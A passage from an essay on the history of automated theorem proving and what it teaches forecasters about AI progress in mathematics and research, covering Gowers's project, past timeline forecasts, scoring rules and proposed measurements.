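Cryptographers, by contrast, look for problems that are hard in typical cases and not just in the worst case. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the Computational Complexity blog, observes that AI and other advances in computing have brought most of the good consequences people expected from P = NP, while codes remain unbreakable. We would expect this if many useful problems are much easier than the worst case.

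Nobody has proved that the problems mathematicians pose are easy. Dean and Naibo call for a theory of "natural case complexity", which would give more weight to statements that people are likely to formulate or find important. Rabin drew attention to the issue in 1974, but Dean and Naibo know of no general attempt to develop such a theory.

In OpenAI's October release, the nearest thing to a measurement, a model solved or advanced about 9 per cent of the problems it attempted. OpenAI chose the problems, and one short failed attempt does not show that a problem is inherently hard. Even so, most were questions that people had posed but failed to answer, so the result is hard to reconcile with Rabin's "almost always".

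### Why mathematicians can find proofs at all

The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers drew a different lesson from the same hardness theorems. In his April 2022 blog post *Announcing an automatic theorem proving project*, which has a section titled "Why is mathematics easy?", he asks how mathematicians regularly find long and complicated proofs if no practical method works in general.

Gowers's broad answer is that mathematicians consider only a tiny fraction of all possible statements, and that the proofs they find have much more structure than the definition of a formal proof requires. There may also be short statements whose only proofs are "utterly bizarre and idea-free", and nobody will ever find those proofs because the search would take too long. Gowers wanted to know exactly what makes the other proofs possible to find, and why people find them with so little backtracking.

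Part of the explanation is that mathematicians choose their problems. Gowers (2023) says they have to judge which statements are probably true, which are likely to have easy proofs and which would have interesting consequences. These judgements favour problems that people can solve. Famous open problems are a sample biased the other way, because people have tried and failed to solve them. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024), which builds on Gowers's work, raises the possibility that some fertile fields of mathematics, based on new axioms, are essentially impossible to build from the systems we have now.

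Gowers hoped to answer the question by programming a computer to find proofs as people do. This approach is called human-oriented, while the machine-oriented approach exploits a computer's speed and memory. Ganesalingam and Gowers (2013) described an early program that wrote up its proofs in a human style, which they thought was possible only because the program closely mirrored how mathematicians think. *Outline of a proof-finding algorithm* (Gowers 2022) describes a later algorithm for "sufficiently routine" proofs, such as the proof that a union of two closed sets is closed. The project allowed large searches only where human mathematicians would need them too. Gowers argued that letting a program try silly options avoided the central question.

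The mathematical results of 2026 came from a different approach. On the day of Gowers's announcement, Azerbayev predicted in *Reflections on Timothy Gowers' Manifesto* (2022) that studying the question would be very fruitful but that a prover built from hand-written rules would almost certainly not reach human level. Azerbayev argued that the way people find proofs is probably too complicated for anyone to write down, as seems to be true of playing Go, and that only machine learning could find a working equivalent. Azerbayev compared this to language, where GPT-3 could write fluent text although nobody had an adequate theory of meaning.

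In *How do human mathematicians avoid big searches?* (2017), Gowers gave reasons to think that computers would probably surpass people at finding proofs within a few decades. The 2022 project's short-term aim was to produce, within a few years, programs useful at the level of a first-year undergraduate. In May 2026, after trying ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, Gowers reported "a fairly large revision" upwards in his assessment of what language models can do in mathematics. In the abstract of an Isaac Newton Institute talk, *What role is there, if any, for human-oriented automatic theorem proving today?*, he still defends the study of how people find proofs, but "more tentatively" than before.

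Trained models can now find many proofs that people could not, but no one can yet explain what makes those proofs findable. Until someone can, we cannot reliably tell from an open question alone whether a machine will answer it within an hour or not at all.

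## What this history can tell forecasters of automated research

Since 1958, people have been forecasting when machines would prove important theorems. Some of their dates were decades too early, and others were decades too late.

### Too early, or without a date

In 1958 Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion and a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, by Dean and Naibo, quotes Simon and Newell's reason, "the speed with which research in this field is progressing". Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, a year after EQP solved the Robbins problem. Both predictions therefore came true almost thirty years late, if the Robbins theorem counts as important. If an important theorem is one that most mathematicians would recognise, the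 second prediction took until 2026. Howlett's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* (2026) reports that a mathematician compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof to Deep Blue's victory.

The best evidence for automated mathematics in 1958 was the Logic Theorist, which had proved 38 theorems from the start of *Principia Mathematica*. Wang's programs soon showed that *Principia* was an unusually easy test. Simon and Newell had seen fast progress on short proofs, but the search grew much faster than they expected once the proofs got longer.

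In 1992 the prover researcher Art Quaife expected that "such crushers as Riemann's hypothesis and Goldbach's conjecture" would one day be within reach of automated reasoning programs. He was right about the Riemann hypothesis, but he based his forecast on steady improvement in theorem-proving software, and the proof came 34 years later from a mathematician working with a language model. The logician Paul Cohen reportedly made an even broader prediction in the 1970s, that computers would replace mathematicians "at some unspecified future time" (quoted in Quanta Magazine's *How Close Are Computers to Automating Mathematical Reasoning?*). Because that forecast has no date, nobody can plan around it or prove it wrong.

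### Too late

The same article reports that Gowers expected computers to out-reason mathematicians by 2099. An early arrival does not make that forecast false, but people who relied on it would have thought they had much more time. In *Mathematical Reasoning and the Computer*, Buzzard (2024) wrote that machines proving deep conjectures by themselves was "currently" science fiction. The journal received the article in September 2023, three years before the Navier–Stokes proof. Buzzard declined to speculate about the future, and this accurate description of the present was no guide to the next three years. In June 2026, Howlett (2026), in *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations*, covered new results that seemed to challenge AI's promise on the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI announced its proof less than three months later.

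Several groups had made numerical forecasts of when AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd (2026) collects some of them in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Others come from a Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) panel that includes 339 experts, which Tetlock and Karger (2025) describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. FRI also asks 60 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The forecasting site Metaculus has a similar question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024).

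| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | Median date about 2054 |
| Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, early 2025 | Perhaps a year and a half away |
| FRI's experts, 2025 | 20.4% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| FRI's superforecasters, 2025 | 20.5% by 2030 |
| Todd | 7% by December 2027 |
| 17 people on Metaculus | 26.5% before 2030, median December 2035 |

FRI's question includes cases where AI substantially assists, while Metaculus's requires that an AI work independently and that the paper appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Even so, the median forecasts of the AI researchers and FRI's experts are more than fifteen years apart, so the forecasts depended heavily on who was asked and how.

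Hassabis came closest. OpenAI's proof appeared about twenty months after his statement, although he had been talking about his own company. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster whom FRI interviewed for *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, gave 40 per cent by 2030, twice the panel's median. Hassabis's statement influenced that number most, and Mayland had to decide whether to believe it, since company leaders know about unreleased systems but also have reasons to exaggerate. Todd finds that, over the previous 18 months, things AI company leaders expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. But Simon and Newell were equally confident insiders, so being an insider doesn't make a forecast reliable.

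### How the scoring rules change the verdict

Some of the low forecasts may still score well. FRI counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, accepts the solution. The institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. A proof announced in September 2026 therefore cannot count before September 2028. The institute took seven years to accept Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the first of the seven problems to be solved. With the same delay, the Navier–Stokes proof would count in 2033, and the answer to FRI's question for 2030 could be "no".

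Todd calls his 7 per cent forecast "woefully off", which is fair if the question is when AI would find a proof, but under FRI's rules it may have been too high. Mayland gave only 2 per cent for 2027 because of the two-year wait. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that nobody had claimed a prize for the AI-assisted solutions as of 3 December 2026. OpenAI has said it will not seek one.

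The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, squares the gap between the probability and the outcome. A forecast of 20 per cent gets a penalty of 0.64 if the answer is "yes" and 0.04 if it is "no". The penalty could therefore differ by a factor of sixteen depending on how long journals and a committee take.

### What Todd got wrong, and what other forecasters got right

FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems whose answers a program can check, has no such delay. Todd forecast that AI would score 32 per cent by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. Models reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026.

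Todd gives several reasons for his error. Progress sped up after 2024, but he placed many of his estimates halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also read a rise from 2 to 4 per cent as small, though on a curve that keeps doubling it is as large a step as a rise from 10 to 20. And he thought the gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new insights might be bigger than it turned out to be. This last mistake is the most useful to other forecasters, because rapid gains on FrontierMath turned out to be a good early sign of results on open problems.

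Forecasters do not always underestimate progress. In a survey of forecasts for 2025, the median forecast for the FrontierMath benchmark was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7 per cent, according to the research institute Epoch AI. The survey's one large miss was on the Cybench benchmark, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviews an older survey, in which 352 AI scientists predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and judges their forecasts "just right" overall after six years. Moving every expert's date earlier would therefore have made some good forecasts worse.

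### A guarantee without a time limit

Forecasters might conclude from this history that a guarantee with no time limit cannot be used to predict a date. The completeness theorem was as true in 1958 as in 2026, so it gave no reason to expect automated mathematics in one year rather than the other.

A guarantee of completeness can still change a forecast. Suppose someone in 1930 gave a 40 per cent chance that no mechanical procedure could ever prove deep theorems, and spread the other 60 per cent over future dates. After learning that a complete procedure exists, they should drop the 40 per cent and multiply the probability of each date by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. The relative probabilities of the dates stay the same.

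Knowing that something is possible may bring it about sooner, because people start working on it. Herbrand's theorem gave the builders of the first general provers a design to start from, and OpenAI began its Navier–Stokes effort after hearing rumours of progress elsewhere. But those rumours suggested that the systems of 2026 could solve such problems, which is information about timing. The completeness theorem contains no such information, and the provers it encouraged in the 1950s did not solve the famous problems.

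### Gains that predict only their own method

Measurements of a method's past performance predict its future performance fairly well. For example, once a saturation prover has passed its Peter Principle Point, giving it more time produces few additional proofs.

They are much less informative about other methods. Each doubling of AlphaProof's search time added only about 1.2 percentage points on past Olympiad problems. If that trend had continued, search alone would have needed about 1,800 chip-days per problem to match what training on variants achieved with 500.

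A critic could reply that forecasters should follow trends across many methods instead of the progress of one. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) supports this. It measured a task's length by how long human professionals take to complete it, and found that the length of tasks AI agents could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months for six years. The trend continued even though the agents' design and training changed a great deal over that period.

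A forecast based on such a trend can be useful despite large errors in the absolute numbers. If the measured task lengths are ten times too high, the forecast is off by 3.3 doublings, or about 23 months. Errors in the doubling time matter more. Going from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month (167 hours) requires 7.4 doublings, which is 52 months at the measured rate but only 30 if each doubling takes four months. Most forecasters on FRI's panel expected the length of tasks that agents complete 80 per cent of the time to reach three hours by the end of 2026. According to Todd, it reached three hours in April.

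The critic is right that trends across methods can be better guides, but a forecaster still has to pick the right trend. The share of TPTP problems that provers could solve also covers many systems and strategies, yet it rose from only 78 to 80 per cent between 2015 and 2023. A forecast of machine mathematics based on it would have been badly wrong. Even a good measure can stop being useful when its tasks become too easy for the models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

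The date of a particular result also depends on what people contribute. According to Quanta Magazine, the mathematician Diego Córdoba said that ten years earlier "nobody believed" that Navier–Stokes solutions could break down. That began to change after Thomas Hou and Guo Luo found in 2013 that the simpler Euler equations can break down inside a cylinder. Their work made the problem easier to attack, but no measure of AI progress would have included it.

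### What stagnation predicts

A third possible lesson is that one method's stagnation is weak evidence about how its successor will do. While first-order provers were gaining those two percentage points, language models were improving rapidly. Avigad recalls that when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, mathematicians laughed at how badly it did mathematics. By March 2026 he expected AI to be able to prove theorems better than mathematicians "soon".

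The problem with this lesson is that a successor may take a very long time to arrive. Suppose that every January from 1958 a forecaster had predicted that no machine would find a proof for a problem as famous as Navier–Stokes that year. The forecaster would have been right 68 times and wrong once, in 2026. Laplace's rule is a standard way to estimate the chance that something that has not happened in n attempts will happen on the next. It gives 1/(n + 2), which for 2026 would have been 1/70, or 1.4 per cent.

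By then, a forecaster had better evidence than the long run of failures. AI systems had reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024 and gold-medal standard in 2025. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten questions from their own research whose answers they had not yet published. The two publicly available models they tried did poorly, but Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system, answered six of the ten correctly.

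So for decades, past stagnation was a good guide to future progress, until a different method began to improve on the same kind of problem. After that, the new method's results were more informative than the old one's history. But the Navier–Stokes proof came only 26 months after the silver medal, so forecasters had little warning.

### Cheap checking

The fourth possible lesson is that AI advances fastest where a program can check results with little computation. AlphaProof could learn from millions of problems because Lean checked each proof automatically. A developer training a system to write good history books has no comparable way to score its attempts.

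But the history of provers contradicts the simplest version of this claim, that automation succeeds wherever results are easy to check. Provers could always check proofs easily, yet for about sixty years they made little difference to mathematics. AlphaProof solved far fewer combinatorics problems than algebra problems, although Lean checks both equally well. The language models that succeeded in 2025 and 2026 also found many of their proofs without a formal checker.

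Results from AI research also do not fit neatly with the claim that easy checking is the main factor in what can be automated. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that in November 2026 OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing code for inference, which means running trained models for users. The claim might lead one to expect the opposite, because a machine can test whether inference code works and how fast it is, while monitoring a run may require judging whether an odd pattern matters. However, the two kinds of task may differ in other ways, and a lot of monitoring may be routine.

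Easy checking seems to help mainly when a system can learn from its own attempts. It allows extensive practice, but it does not determine how hard the problems are or how well the system learns from them.

### Research outside mathematics

A mathematician can prove a theorem at a desk, but most research also involves experiments, and someone has to decide which ones are worth doing. The most detailed figures on automated research come from OpenAI's own staff. In September, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated that agents working alone completed 46 per cent of assigned tasks that would take a person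 two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March.

If agents did 46 per cent of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go 1/0.54, or about 1.9, times as fast. If the agents' share were 90 per cent, it would go ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent a hundred times. Completing 46 per cent of the measured tasks would speed up research by less than 1.9 times, because those tasks are only the ones that researchers chose to hand over, and people still have to describe the tasks and check the results.

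Longer tasks also required more help. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports OpenAI's finding that people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up only a small part of what the agents did. Fortune (2026) reports that experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's researchers also had much more computing power by then, so the agents' share of the increase is unknown. Epoch AI's InnovationEval separately tests whether AI can automate AI research, and the early answer is no, according to Owen's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026).

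OpenAI wrote in September that its staff still choose what to work on and which results to follow up. It also expected bottlenecks to keep overall progress from rising as fast as its figures for code and experiments. If tests take up half of a project's time, for example, speeding up everything else can at most double its pace.

### The case for wider transfer

There is also evidence that general models' abilities already extend beyond mathematics, for example to forecasting, where nobody can check a prediction until the outcome is known. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs with ten professional forecasters. On a scale where zero means equal performance, the programs scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −0.26 in the summer of 2026. The 2026 difference is far too small to show that the professionals were better,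 though four of them still beat every individual program.

de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had doubted that language models were suited to forecasting, because they seemed poor at producing new insights. Their solutions to open mathematical problems changed his mind. De Neufville works with a company that sells AI forecasts, but Wilson's results support his assessment of how good the programs have become.

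The forecasting results are good evidence against the view that these models can only do mathematics. They are weaker evidence that models can run a research programme, because people had already chosen the questions and decided how to score the answers. Developers can also test a forecasting program on past questions with known answers, so practice doesn't require waiting for new outcomes.

The history of one field is a small sample, and theorem proving has had only a few major changes of method since the 1950s. The successes of 2026 came from a handful of related models within a few months, so the hundreds of solved problems are not independent tests of what AI can do in research. Progress in chess and Go also came rapidly after a long wait, but people choose those examples partly because they resemble mathematics. The four lessons may help a forecaster decide what evidence to look for,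 but they do not justify predicting a date for automated research.

### Measurements that would help

Several measurements could show whether the pattern in mathematics will extend to other research:

- **Tasks matched for difficulty.** Researchers could compare tasks that take people equally long, where a program can check some of the results and others need an expert or an experiment. If models succeed equally often at both, cheap checking is a poor predictor.
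- **Judgement scored by outcomes.** Models could choose between proposals for studies that are finished but unpublished. This would test whether they can predict which research works, without relying on experts' opinions.
- **Results with computing power held fixed.** A company could give randomly chosen teams more agents but the same budget for experiments, then compare their findings after a year. Counting lines of code or experiments would not be enough.
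- **Interventions on longer tasks.** If people have to step in about as often per hour of work as tasks grow from a day to a month, agents remain assistants. If interventions become rare, agents are taking over more of the direction.
- **Time from hypothesis to test.** If laboratories keep testing at the same pace while hypotheses pile up, faster reasoning will have little effect on the rate of discovery.
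- **Repeated attempts at a fixed list of open problems.** OpenAI could publish all of the roughly 4,000 problems it tried in October, including the failures. Running an old model with a larger budget and a new model with the old budget would then separate the effect of more computing power from that of better models.
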